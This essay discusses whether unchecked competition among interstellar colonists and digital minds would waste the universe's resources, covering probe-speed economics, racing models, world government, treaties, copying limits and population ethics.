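Hanson's frontier depends on colonists stopping often. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg builds on a proposal he made earlier with Stuart Armstrong, in which a civilisation uses a small part of one solar system to send a probe directly to every galaxy it can reach. Each probe then copies itself and sends the copies to the stars around it, so expansion takes two generations rather than Hanson's thousands.

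The difference greatly affects selection. If locusts leave 1% more successors than other colonists in each generation, their numbers relative to the others grow by 2% over two generations and by a factor of about 440 million over 2,000.

Long hops also reduce the reward for growing quickly. In the earlier example, each colony grew for 100 years and its probes flew for 100 years, so growth halved the average speed. A flight of 2.5 million light years, about the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, takes 2.8 million years at 90% of light speed. A century of growth on arrival adds less than 0.004% to that. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) makes the same point about intergalactic expansion generally, where travel takes far longer than probes need to reproduce.

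Hanson's chapter assumes that probes couldn't fly that far without stopping, at least not quickly and reliably. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) cites an analysis that found travel between galaxies is essentially no harder than travel between stars and takes essentially no more resources, only more time. Nobody has tested a probe over even one light year, so this engineering disagreement remains unsettled. Sandberg himself warns that if interstellar gravel is more common than expected, the number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with distance.

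Cosmic expansion slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so a probe that starts at half the speed of light can travel further if it stops to refuel. Stopping once every billion years extends its reach by 86%, while refuelling continuously would extend it by only 90%. Even colonists who want to go as far as possible would therefore have little reason to stop often.

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) describes probes that scoop up thin gas as they fly and build copies of themselves without stopping. This could restore Hanson's many generations, because a line of such probes could reproduce many times between galaxies. But the probes would have to accelerate everything they scooped up to their own speed, and the energy needed rises steeply near the speed of light.

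### The price of speed

The same cost limits how much anyone can gain by burning more fuel. Suppose a civilisation turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Sandberg shows that the probes' speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light.

| Share of mass made into probes | Fuel per kilogram of probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Arrival behind a light signal after a billion light years |
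|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 kg | 0.866 | 155 million years |
| 10% | 9 kg | 0.995 | 5 million years |
| 1% | 99 kg | 0.99995 | 50,000 years |

The first extra 8 kg of fuel saves 150 million years, while the next 90 kg saves only about 5 million. But a system goes to whoever arrives first by any margin, so these diminishing returns aren't enough on their own to show that nobody would burn much to go faster, as is sometimes argued. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a speed increase of one part in a billion is worth delaying a launch by a year.

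Other limits on a probe's speed are harder to overcome by spending more resources. A probe has to stop, and unless something outside slows it down, it must carry the fuel to do so. With a perfect engine, a probe at 0.866 of light speed needs a launch mass of 3.7 times its payload, and one at 0.995 needs about 20 times. With a fusion rocket, even the slower probe needs about 64,000 times. Gas between the stars also strikes the probe like a beam of radiation. By Sandberg's estimate, a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, though a long thin probe could go faster. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* argues that the difficulty of launching fast probes rises so steeply within a narrow range of speeds that all ambitious civilisations would face much the same practical limit.

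Getting close to that limit might use very little of what the racers capture. If engineers could turn matter into energy freely, as Sandberg assumes, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed towards each of the roughly 10^22 stars in the reachable universe. At a far higher speed, the faint background light of the universe starts to create particles when it hits the probes. Reaching that speed would take about 100 million times as much mass as launching them at 86.6% of light speed. If the slower launch used one solar system's mass, the faster one would use the mass of about 100 million solar systems, or one for every 100 trillion reachable stars.

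*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* finds that fast expanders come to dominate the universe even if they appear rarely. This supports Hanson's claim that selection favours speed. But Sandberg's figures suggest that a colonist can travel about as fast as anyone and arrive with nearly all its resources still unused.

A group may do better to invest briefly in growth than to burn all its resources on an immediate launch. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. The stronger group has 80% of a solar system's resources, launches at once at 0.83 of light speed, and arrives after 240 years. If the weaker group also launched at once, it would reach only 0.55 of light speed and take 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. For this to work,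 it has to spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources. The stronger group could do the same and win, so the general rule that more resources beat fewer still holds. Hanson's colonists similarly wait until growth slows before they leave.

Sandberg concludes that settling space quickly need not waste significant resources, but he allows for exceptions. Once everyone travels at the speed limit, a group can still improve its chances by sending more probes, which could use up any amount of resources. People could also use resources too early. Sandberg cites an earlier argument that energy may support up to 10^30 times as much activity in the very distant future, so early conflicts could prevent an enormous amount of later activity even if they left most stars intact.

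### Races that everyone would like to end

The lottery tickets are easiest to understand with a small model, which comes from the same online discussion as the game of surrender. Two groups each own half a galaxy, and there is one more galaxy to win. Each group gets a share of it in proportion to what it spends on probes. If one spends a and the other spends b, the first ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

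When both groups want to own as much as possible, each spends 0.25 galaxies, because spending slightly more would use up as much as it wins. They split the new galaxy evenly and end up with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without a race, each would own a full galaxy. Strategy-stealing works perfectly here, since neither group gains on the other, but the race still consumes a quarter of the total.

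Locusts care only about capturing new territory and spend all they have. If they replace one of the groups, the other does better by spending 0.21 and accepting a smaller share instead of copying them.

| Situation | Spent by the group with other goals | Share of the new galaxy | What it owns at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to split | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Race against a similar group | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
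| Race against locusts | 0.21 | 29% | 0.59 |
| Race against locusts, copying them | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

Carlsmith separated these two kinds of contest in his 2025 talk. Two groups that want resources in order to use them would both like to stop racing, even if one wants happy people and the other wants paperclips. Locusts have no use for the resources that stopping would save, so offering them a share would not persuade them to stop. Carlsmith thinks this makes locust values the hardest version of the problem.

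The locusts' willingness to burn everything helps them less when there is more to win. Suppose there are ten new galaxies instead of one. The group with other goals then does best by spending its whole half galaxy, just as locusts would, and each side gets five. The race destroys one galaxy out of 11. If the winners then raced for 100 more galaxies, the same reasoning would apply. This example illustrates Shulman's argument that good colonists lose little by racing as hard as the locusts while most of the universe is still to be won.

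Even so, the locusts would own half. Shulman thought an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe settled entirely by Eudaimonians, which is far better than nothing but still a huge loss.

How worrying locusts are depends partly on whether they would exist. Carlsmith admits that he can pick the most troublesome values imaginable, and that real competition may never produce them. But a mind doesn't have to be a pure locust to have some of the advantage. Any mind that starts to value expansion for its own sake becomes slightly more like a locust, and selection could favour it at each step if there were enough steps. Long hops would also reduce this risk, because they would leave fewer chances for such a change to spread.

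Carlsmith also lists disadvantages unrelated to burning resources. Good agents might refuse to lie or cause suffering, spend more effort on protecting fragile humans, or stop to think while others launch. Stopping to think could matter a great deal in a race that rewards an early start. A society that spent 1,000 years deciding what to do with the universe would lose far more territory from the delay than from Shulman's stored instructions.

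One commenter, who once thought Hanson was probably right, recently looked into the question and put the chance that an uncoordinated race would squander most of the galaxy's resources at about 30%. That estimate seems reasonable to me. Hanson's mechanism works if colonists travel in short hops over many generations and can quickly turn stars into fuel. If a probe can reach a distant galaxy in a single flight at close to the maximum speed, the main remaining danger is that racers compete by sending more probes, though most of them would have good reason to call off that contest.

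They would have to do so early. Hanson notes that while growth and invention continue near Earth, a richer and more advanced centre can overrun colonists who break the rules. Once growth there slows and enough colonists with different values are moving away fast enough, no threat or reward from home can catch up with them.

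## Could anything stop the competition?

A rule that binds colonists has to take effect before they leave. On Earth there might be even less time, because digital minds could multiply in weeks. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The term doesn't cover competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election. An evolutionary future might still turn out well. Assadi thinks any of three things could in principle prevent one: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or an advantage of defence over attack so large that people can ignore their rivals.

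Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so they outnumbered them and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, and most people would probably have rejected the change if anyone could have asked them. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Nobody could govern or negotiate across a continent at the time, and on the mainland a band of foragers couldn't hold its land against a larger village.

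Choice seems to matter more today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and they haven't collapsed as a result. But this freedom may be temporary. Assadi points out that technology now changes too fast for the institutions best suited to one period to spread everywhere before the next begins. Selection could catch up once invention slows, as in Hanson's argument about the dream time.

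### One government for everyone

A world government could forbid practices that are profitable but disliked, and there would be no outsiders to gain by continuing them. The largest human organisations have grown from bands to empires to superpowers, and Bostrom thinks the logical end of this trend is a single power. Assadi counters that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, and one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

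States might give up their power voluntarily, though existing global bodies can do little to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building bombs, but it can't use force. A new ideology could also unite states unexpectedly. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires but not foreseen the rise of Islam.

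The alternative is for one country to conquer the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% with the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That is generous, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Reaching 95% would require a gain of more than 100-fold. Even 95% of world output might not be enough for conquest, since North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but has nuclear weapons and a lot of artillery within range of Seoul. But a country that learned to block nuclear missiles before anyone else might conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

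Advanced AI would make a lasting government more feasible. AI officials need not age or die, and if their goals drifted, someone could restore them to an earlier state. This helps with succession but not with getting everyone to accept the government in the first place.

### Why a local effort might fail

Bostrom argues that only a *singleton* could control evolution. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. That power could be a democratic government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that ensures its own enforcement. A sufficiently firm treaty among many powers would therefore also be a singleton.

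Suppose one country subsidises minds that spend time on art and friendship. Unless those activities make the minds more productive, the subsidy takes resources away from growth. If a rival's economy doubles every month and the subsidy makes the country's own growth 5% slower, two economies that start out equal will diverge until the rival's is eight times as large after five years. Selection then acts on countries as well as on minds. The country may eventually be overrun, or give up the subsidy to avoid that. Leaders who see the danger coming may cut the subsidy at once, long before any rival attacks.

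This argument is convincing while the powers are still expanding and can threaten each other. It is weaker if a small country can safely keep what it has, as many small countries do now. The country would still lose its chance at unclaimed resources, but its way of life could survive.

Bostrom also describes a way for worthwhile lives to survive open conflict. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it. When war threatened, rival alliances would bid for allies, and some eudaemonic agents could join the eventual winner on terms it could never break. He considers this route wasteful and risky, and it still ends in a singleton.

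### Taxes, subsidies and bans

Among minds that work without joy or consciousness, a singleton would need to restrain only those that threatened to take over the eudaemonic agents' place in the economy. Bostrom expects many of these minds to be harmless or useful to eudaemonic agents, as other species are to humans.

He considers banning the outsourcing of mental abilities but thinks a ban would sacrifice a lot of output, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get work done. He prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that keep their abilities. If each rented module were taxed at $4 a day, the upload who saves $3 a day by renting an arithmetic module would do her own sums, but she would still rent a language module that saved her $20 a day. The most valuable outsourcing would continue, and the tax would help fund the subsidy.

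A flat tax, though, protects the abilities that would save the least money to replace, and these may not be the ones that matter. If an executive module saves a mind more than any other module would, the mind will hand over its decision-making while still doing its own arithmetic. A better tax would depend on how much of value each step destroys, which nobody knows how to measure. Subsidies for conscious minds have a related problem, because they reward any mind that can pass the test for consciousness, whether or not it is conscious. Bostrom would reserve bans for the most dangerous types, such as powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

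Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this can be left to the market, where people who value art and friendship can pay for them. The first is that minds that care only about productivity may become powerful enough to rob the others, either openly or by influencing governments to pass unfair laws. Even perfect enforcement of existing property rights would leave nearly all of space to whoever gets there first.

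The second is that values can drift, so that people who would have paid for such lives no longer want to. He suggests that minds could guard against this with "safety pacts". Before an upload changed itself, it would give a trusted friend, or a copy of its earlier self, the power to reverse the change.

The third is that the survival of worthwhile lives may be a *public good*, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a million people would each give $50 to ensure that eudaemonic agents still exist in the distant future, and a fund of $10 million would be enough. Everyone would be better off if each gave $10. But each $10 is only a millionth of the fund, so most people will keep their money and hope that others pay. This problem mainly affects the lives of strangers in the distant future. It is smaller for people's own lives, since someone who enjoys friendship has reason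 enough to make time for it.

### Agreements among many powers

People have often managed shared resources without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for starting positions, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves. Assadi takes this example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and adds the international campaign to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the fishers could see each other's boats, and they couldn't quickly copy themselves as digital minds could.

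Rivals who would both gain from an agreement may still fail to reach one because they can't share information safely. For example, if the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, it might reveal how to attack them. Cryptography might eventually let a country prove one fact while hiding everything else.

The other main obstacle is commitment. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, so it takes 60% of the disputed territory without a fight. The extra territory makes it even stronger, and nothing stops it from asking for more. Assadi mentions two remedies. Each country could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the agreement, or they could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce the agreement on their own.

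*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) discusses how rivals could trust such a machine. If the less skilled side designs it and the more skilled side inspects it, neither can easily hide a trick from the other. This fails if the less skilled side can't design a good enough machine. A 2015 programming contest shows how hard it can be to spot a trick. Contestants had to write harmless-looking software for verifying nuclear disarmament that would secretly help one side cheat. The winner's program could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

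Some futurists expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because an AI built like today's systems might not understand its own workings much better than people understand their brains. Bostrom and Shulman add that AI seems better suited to enforcing agreements than to reaching them, and that the same tools could also help cartels and despots.

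Agreement would be easier if the parties wanted similar things. Assadi considers whether wealth might leave people with less to fight over, better evidence might settle disputes that are really about facts, and moral reflection might lead everyone to the same conclusions. All of these assume that minds keep something like human psychology. If selection has already produced minds with locust values, there may be nothing to offer them in return for their agreement.

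### Copies that act as one

Agreements would also be easier to enforce if each side could fully trust its own officials, and copying might make that possible. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A member would accept deletion, knowing that copies of her would carry on her life's work. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He acknowledges that deleting one copy while others live on is a different case, but the survey suggests that some people could accept it.

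Shulman expects such groups to be very productive. They could use short-lived copies, much like Hanson's spurs, each started from a moment when the worker was most alert. They could train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. Shared values would let them limit their numbers, as Hanson expects some families of copies to do, without relying on patents. When everyone else earns barely enough to live on, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid them for hardware.

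Countries that banned superorganisms would risk falling behind those that allowed them, and might also be in more danger of attack. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for a country of ordinary individuals, but a superorganism might see it as a temporary loss of workers. If its population could double every month, it would recover in a little over three months and own its enemy's resources as well.

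The same loyalty could help end the competition. A government could staff its police with copies of one trusted mind and regularly replace each with a fresh copy before its values could drift. Two rival superorganisms could send out joint inspection teams. Shulman imagines housing each team in an open-source program, letting both sides watch what the team sees, and allowing it to send only short public messages so that nobody could pass on secrets. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier state would erase anything they learned that might help in an attack. If enough superorganisms joined, such a scheme would amount to a singleton.

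Shulman thinks superorganisms would want an agreement to limit competition, since each would otherwise face pressure to make risky changes to its own minds. But competition might already have given them inhuman values by the time they reached one. He therefore suggests choosing and shaping the first emulations carefully.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow so large. Animals and human organisations tend to share values closely on small scales, such as within a body or a team, but much less on large ones. Copies that adapt to different jobs become hard to merge, and a group that keeps resetting them to one version loses much of what they learn. He thinks property, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains with fewer drawbacks. A mind could agree, before it is copied, that the copy's life will end when it can no longer cover its expenses. He expects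 organisations somewhat larger than today's, but sees no particular reason for one of them to cover the world.

Hanson's objection is strong for research and other work that depends on learning. It is weaker against the proposal for inspection teams, because both sides want inspectors who learn nothing from the job and never change.

### A defence strong enough to ignore rivals

If groups could protect themselves using few resources, they could live as they liked without a government or a treaty. Foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean had this kind of protection while farmers lacked ships that could reach them, and some still live by foraging. Distance may eventually offer similar protection elsewhere, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them.

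The islanders' protection lasted only until navigation improved, and cosmic expansion will come far too late to help anyone in the next few thousand years. Assadi adds that groups might first have to compete as hard as everyone else and put off living by their own values until they were safe, which would require great patience.

Attack may also be more tempting in a digital world. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a country's people destroys its production, but an attacker who hacks a population of digital minds can replace them and keep the hardware running. They also expect wars and revolutions to come much faster if they happen at digital speed, so a human would have to live through an implausible number of them.

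People disagree about whether defence would have the advantage in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance at perhaps 80%, and inferred that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this. Another comment mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, no ordinary defence would help.

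Strong borders also don't stop competition within a colony. Even if no outsider can attack it, the minds that copy themselves fastest may still crowd out the rest, so the colony needs rules about who can make copies.

### Limits on copying

Bostrom and Shulman give several reasons to regulate the creation of digital minds. Firms and states may lack the sympathy that parents usually feel, so the law should stop them from making minds that won't have good enough lives. A basic income would be unaffordable without limits on copying. Once somebody can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a country has to restrict their creation or give up the principle of one person, one vote.

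Elections could be the first institution to fail. Suppose 1% of a million voters support a small party and double their number every week by copying themselves, while nobody else makes copies. After six weeks they are 39% of the electorate, and after seven they are a majority.

Copying licences and required endowments would limit the number of minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of minimum standards for the kinds of mind that people may create. It also makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering every AI agent from the start, along with the person or company that created it. Each new copy would also have to register when it is made, under a policy stating whether and how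 often the agent may copy itself.

A mind and all its copies could share the original's single vote. If a mind had 127 copies, it and each copy would have 1/128 of a vote, so copying would bring no political gain. This seems fair on the first day but much less fair after 20 years, when the copies may have different jobs, friends and opinions.

In an online discussion, someone suggested giving less weight to voters who closely resemble many others. Another commenter pointed out that this could be evaded by randomly varying unimportant traits, such as each copy's favourite colour, while leaving its politics alone. Even the number of voters may be unclear. Caviola and Saad write that digital minds are hard to count partly because there can be parallel copies of one program, merged memories and dormant copies that run only occasionally.

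Denying votes altogether raises a moral problem. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that it may wrong Emma, an imagined AI with much the same mental make-up as an ordinary adult, to make her live under laws and economic arrangements in which she has no say. Bostrom and Shulman think practical reasons can sometimes justify unequal treatment of minds with equal moral status. For example, a country might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though the copies had done nothing wrong, so that nobody could gain power by making them. Separate jurisdictions, in which humans and digital minds each govern themselves, might avoid some of these conflicts, but only if the stronger side respected the border.

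### Finding hidden copies

Limits on copying give owners a reason to cheat, because the more the limits raise wages, the more a hidden copy earns. Under the endowment rule in the small model, a mind earns 1.5 a year and costs 1 to run, so a hidden copy brings its owner 0.5 a year. If inspectors catch one hidden copy in ten each year, the penalty has to exceed five years' running costs to deter the owner.

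Threatening the copies may not work, because members of a superorganism don't fear deletion. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest penalties aimed at the group's goals or at whoever created its members. They also note that a group spread over several countries could survive action by any one country.

Enforcing a limit on copying also requires finding the copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including privately owned computers. They argue that this could also protect the minds, since an owner could otherwise imprison or torture them in secret. An inspector could be a digital mind that searches a computer thoroughly, reports only whether it found a crime, and forgets everything else. Publishing its code would let people check how it works. Such a search would be far less intrusive than a human one,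 though cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

Inspecting large data centres could be practical, but inspecting small minds scattered across ordinary devices could be much harder. Those minds would still need to sell their work or steal resources, and employers could insist on seeing a registration before paying them.

Inspectors may never reach distant space colonies to enforce a singleton's laws. Bostrom suggests that the singleton could instead give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. It could delay widespread colonisation until it knew how to do this reliably. But a small mistake in the desire would be very hard to correct once copies had carried it to many stars.

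### The cost of control

A power that can inspect every computer and forbid any mind from reproducing could do great harm. Shulman notes that copies of one loyal mind could watch every resident and could serve a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well. Assadi quotes an essay in which the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable, because its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its elite would have no better society to compare it with.

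Carlsmith takes these dangers seriously. Preventing certain values from winning could require bans on some kinds of mind, or limits on reproduction, growth, technology and space travel. He compares this to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Whoever was in control would have to deal with conflicts within the system as well as threats from outside, and notice any gradual drift towards valuing power for its own sake. They would have to do this without stopping society from changing or people from learning.

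He also warns against comparing competition with an ideal version of control. The system people actually get might be incompetent, uniform or hostile to newcomers, like a guild that protects its members from better rivals. Hanson similarly worries that a world government would decay without competitors.

The case for control therefore depends on how bad competition would be. Carlsmith thinks competing minds might keep some knowledge, variety and perhaps consciousness. But he thinks a terrible result is plausible enough that people shouldn't simply let it happen. He tentatively thinks the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least from locust-like values, despite the risks of doing so.

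Bostrom thinks a singleton could be minimal, allowing experiments and different ways of life and stepping in only when something threatened its basic rules. That is more appealing than a world government that plans everyone's life, but it would still be dangerous. To stop a fast copier in time, even a minimal singleton would need to know what was happening almost everywhere and have enough force to act on it. Bostrom says that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime, and he doesn't claim that people should promote a singleton now. Assadi suggests that agreements among many powers may be a more promising goal.

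### How likely is an unchosen future?

Assadi turns his three barriers into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

The probabilities are conditional because the barriers aren't independent. The distrust that prevents a world government, for example, may also prevent a treaty. He doesn't argue for particular values. As an illustration, suppose the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. Then the bound is

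0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

This assumes that humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AI first. If there is a 20% chance that it does, the overall figure falls to 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12.

To get the first figure below 1%, someone would have to be about 78% confident that each barrier would appear if the ones before it had failed, or 99% confident of one of them. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that someone can't dismiss an evolutionary future just because a world government or a treaty is possible.

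The 0.15 is a lower bound because a barrier can exist and still fail. In the illustration, there is a 50% chance of a world government. If one in ten such governments collapsed or let competition continue, that would add 0.05 to the 0.15.

However, the bound also assumes that an unchosen future is certain if all three barriers are missing. Assadi presents this as a view someone might hold, and there are good reasons to question it. Several partial barriers, such as limited treaties and fairly good defences, might together be enough. Selection might have too little time or variation to change much, particularly if a few well-designed minds spread quickly and copy themselves accurately. Patient agents with ordinary values might compete as well as anyone and still have most of the resources when the competition ends. Competition could also happen to lead somewhere people would have chosen. If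 these possibilities leave a 70% chance of an unchosen future when all three barriers are missing, the 0.12 becomes 0.084.

Even that figure doesn't directly measure the risk of poverty. An unchosen future might contain rich owners and few workers, while people who wanted as many minds as possible might deliberately choose a future in which everyone lived at subsistence. The figure also doesn't measure how much value would be lost. If half of all unchosen futures were far worse than what people would have chosen, there would be about a 4% chance of a very large loss by this route.

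A large risk may still be hard to reduce. Assadi measures a problem's tractability as the difference between its probability if nobody acts and its probability if people make the best reasonable effort. He suspects that this difference is small here, because the more competition shapes history regardless of what people decide, the less likely a decision to stop it is to succeed.

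## Would a huge population at subsistence be a loss?

How much would be lost in a future nobody chose depends partly on whether minds at subsistence would have good lives. Their income doesn't determine this, since poor software need not go hungry or fall ill. But a commenter in *Superintelligence 18* points out that avoiding hunger and illness improves a life only so much, and that luxurious surroundings can give only so much pleasure. The rest of a mind's welfare (how well its life goes for it) would depend mainly on its design.

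Suppose a society has 1,000,000 units of resources, and keeping one mind running takes one unit. A welfare of zero means a life that is no better or worse than no life at all. Suppose also that welfare is 1 at subsistence and rises with the logarithm of a mind's resources, so that each doubling adds about 0.7. A mind with 100 units then has a welfare of 5.6. The table compares this case with two others, one in which minds at subsistence are slightly miserable and one in which somebody has designed them to flourish at that level.

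| World | Minds | Units each | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Spacious | 10,000 | 100 | 5.6 | 56,000 |
| Miserable | 1,000,000 | 1 | −1 | −1,000,000 |
| Designed | 1,000,000 | 1 | 50 | 50,000,000 |

Every mind in the crowded, miserable and designed worlds is at subsistence, so we can't tell these worlds apart by wages alone. Whether the outcome is good depends on whether welfare is positive or negative, and a huge population magnifies it either way. (If competition had eliminated consciousness, total welfare would be zero on any theory that ties welfare to feeling.) A good outcome can also fall far short of the best one. Total welfare in the crowded world is well above zero, but it is only 2% of what the same resources produce in the designed world.

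### Theories of population ethics

Adding up welfare is only one way to compare worlds with different numbers of minds. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, surveys the alternatives.

*Totalism* ranks worlds by total welfare, so it ranks the crowded world above the spacious one, which has about 1/18 as much. But it doesn't always favour subsistence. If welfare at one unit were −1 and rose at the same rate, total welfare would be highest with about 135,000 minds at 7.4 units each.

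Totalism implies that, however good the lives in a population are, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*, and it is the standard objection to totalism. For example, 11 trillion people with a welfare of 0.01 each would be better than a billion people with a welfare of 100 each. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit imagines that the worse-off lives contain nothing but muzak and potatoes. He compares the huge population to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains more from every sacrifice people make for it than they lose. Parfit thinks nobody can imagine one life that is millions of times better than ours, but people can imagine a barely good life and a vast number of such lives.

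Rejecting the conclusion is harder than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument that reaches it in small steps, and the example can illustrate them if resources are no longer fixed:

1. Start with 10,000 minds at 5.6 and add 10,000 more at 1. The newcomers have lives worth living and harm nobody, so this doesn't seem to make things worse.
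2. Now put all 20,000 minds at 3.4. Average welfare rises slightly, from 3.3, and everyone is equal, so this seems better.
3. Repeat both steps. After seven rounds, there are 1.28 million minds with a welfare of about 1.2.

If each step is acceptable, the final population is better than the first, and adding newcomers with still lower welfare would continue the descent.

*The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't*, a forum post, argues that the conclusion seems repugnant because people picture a medieval peasant living in squalor, whereas Parfit specified that nothing in these lives is bad. This correction is useful for digital minds, which could be poor without living in squalor. But someone might still regret the loss of the best things in life, even if nobody suffered. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, tries to defend this reaction by arguing that no quantity of some lesser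 goods can outweigh certain better ones, a strong form of *lexical superiority*.

*Averagism* ranks worlds by average welfare, so it prefers the spacious world. *Critical-level* theories subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each mind's welfare before adding up, so an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. In the example, they prefer the spacious world if the critical level is above about 0.95.

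Both approaches have an ugly implication that philosophers call the *Sadistic Conclusion*. Suppose somebody must add either 10,000 minds at 1 or 100 tormented minds at −50 to the spacious world. The first option lowers the average to 3.3, while the second lowers it only to 5.0, so adding the tormented minds is better under averagism. It is also better under a theory with a critical level of 2, where the first option is a loss of 10,000 and the second a loss of 5,200.

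On *person-affecting* views, morality is about making people happy, and there is no moral reason to create happy people. Whether a huge population at subsistence is a loss therefore depends on who already exists. Suppose copying reduces the 10,000 existing minds of the spacious world to subsistence. They lose 46,000 between them, and the good lives of the 990,000 newcomers don't make up for it. If the original minds kept their property and only the newcomers lived at subsistence, nobody would lose anything.

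| View | Crowded world | Spacious world | Is the crowded world worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 56,000 | No |
| Average | 1 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 500,000 | 51,000 | No |
| Critical level of 2 | −1,000,000 | 36,000 | Yes |
| Person-affecting, if the spacious minds already exist and lose their wealth | −46,000 | 0 | Yes |

On a person-affecting view, the main question about a Malthusian future is what it would do to the people who exist now, who are humans. Taken strictly, this view leads to absurd results. As Greaves points out, a theory that counts only people who exist at present can't rank a future population in bliss above one in hell. The miserable and designed worlds would therefore be equally good if nobody in them had been born yet. Shulman and Bostrom note that some person-affecting views avoid this by giving weight to preventing bad lives but none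 to creating good ones. On these views, the miserable world would be bad, but there would still be no reason to create the designed one.

Several philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obvious. Greaves concludes that choosing a theory seems to mean deciding which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. She notes that one can avoid all the existing impossibility results by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and similar conclusions, which is a serious argument for totalism. Under totalism, the crowded world is a loss only compared with something like the designed world.

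### Do a million copies count a million times?

These calculations treat every mind as a separate life, but Hanson's market ends up with hundreds of thousands of lawyers who are nearly all copies of Carl. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether living the same conscious life N times is worth N times as much as living it once, or only about as much. Suppose the crowded world consists of 1,000 different lives, each lived exactly the same way 1,000 times. If repetitions add nothing, its total falls from 1,000,000 to 1,000, and the spacious world is far better as long as its minds are all different. But working copies would soon have different clients and memories, so a rule about exact repetition would seldom apply to them.

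Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) extends the idea to lives or experiences that are merely similar. It begins with an argument that most theories favour a monoculture:

1. Take a world of varied and excellent lives, and raise everyone's welfare to the level of the best life. This is an improvement.
2. Replace everyone with copies of the person who has the best life. The welfare levels are the same as before, so most theories say that nothing has been lost.
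3. The uniform world is therefore better than the varied one.

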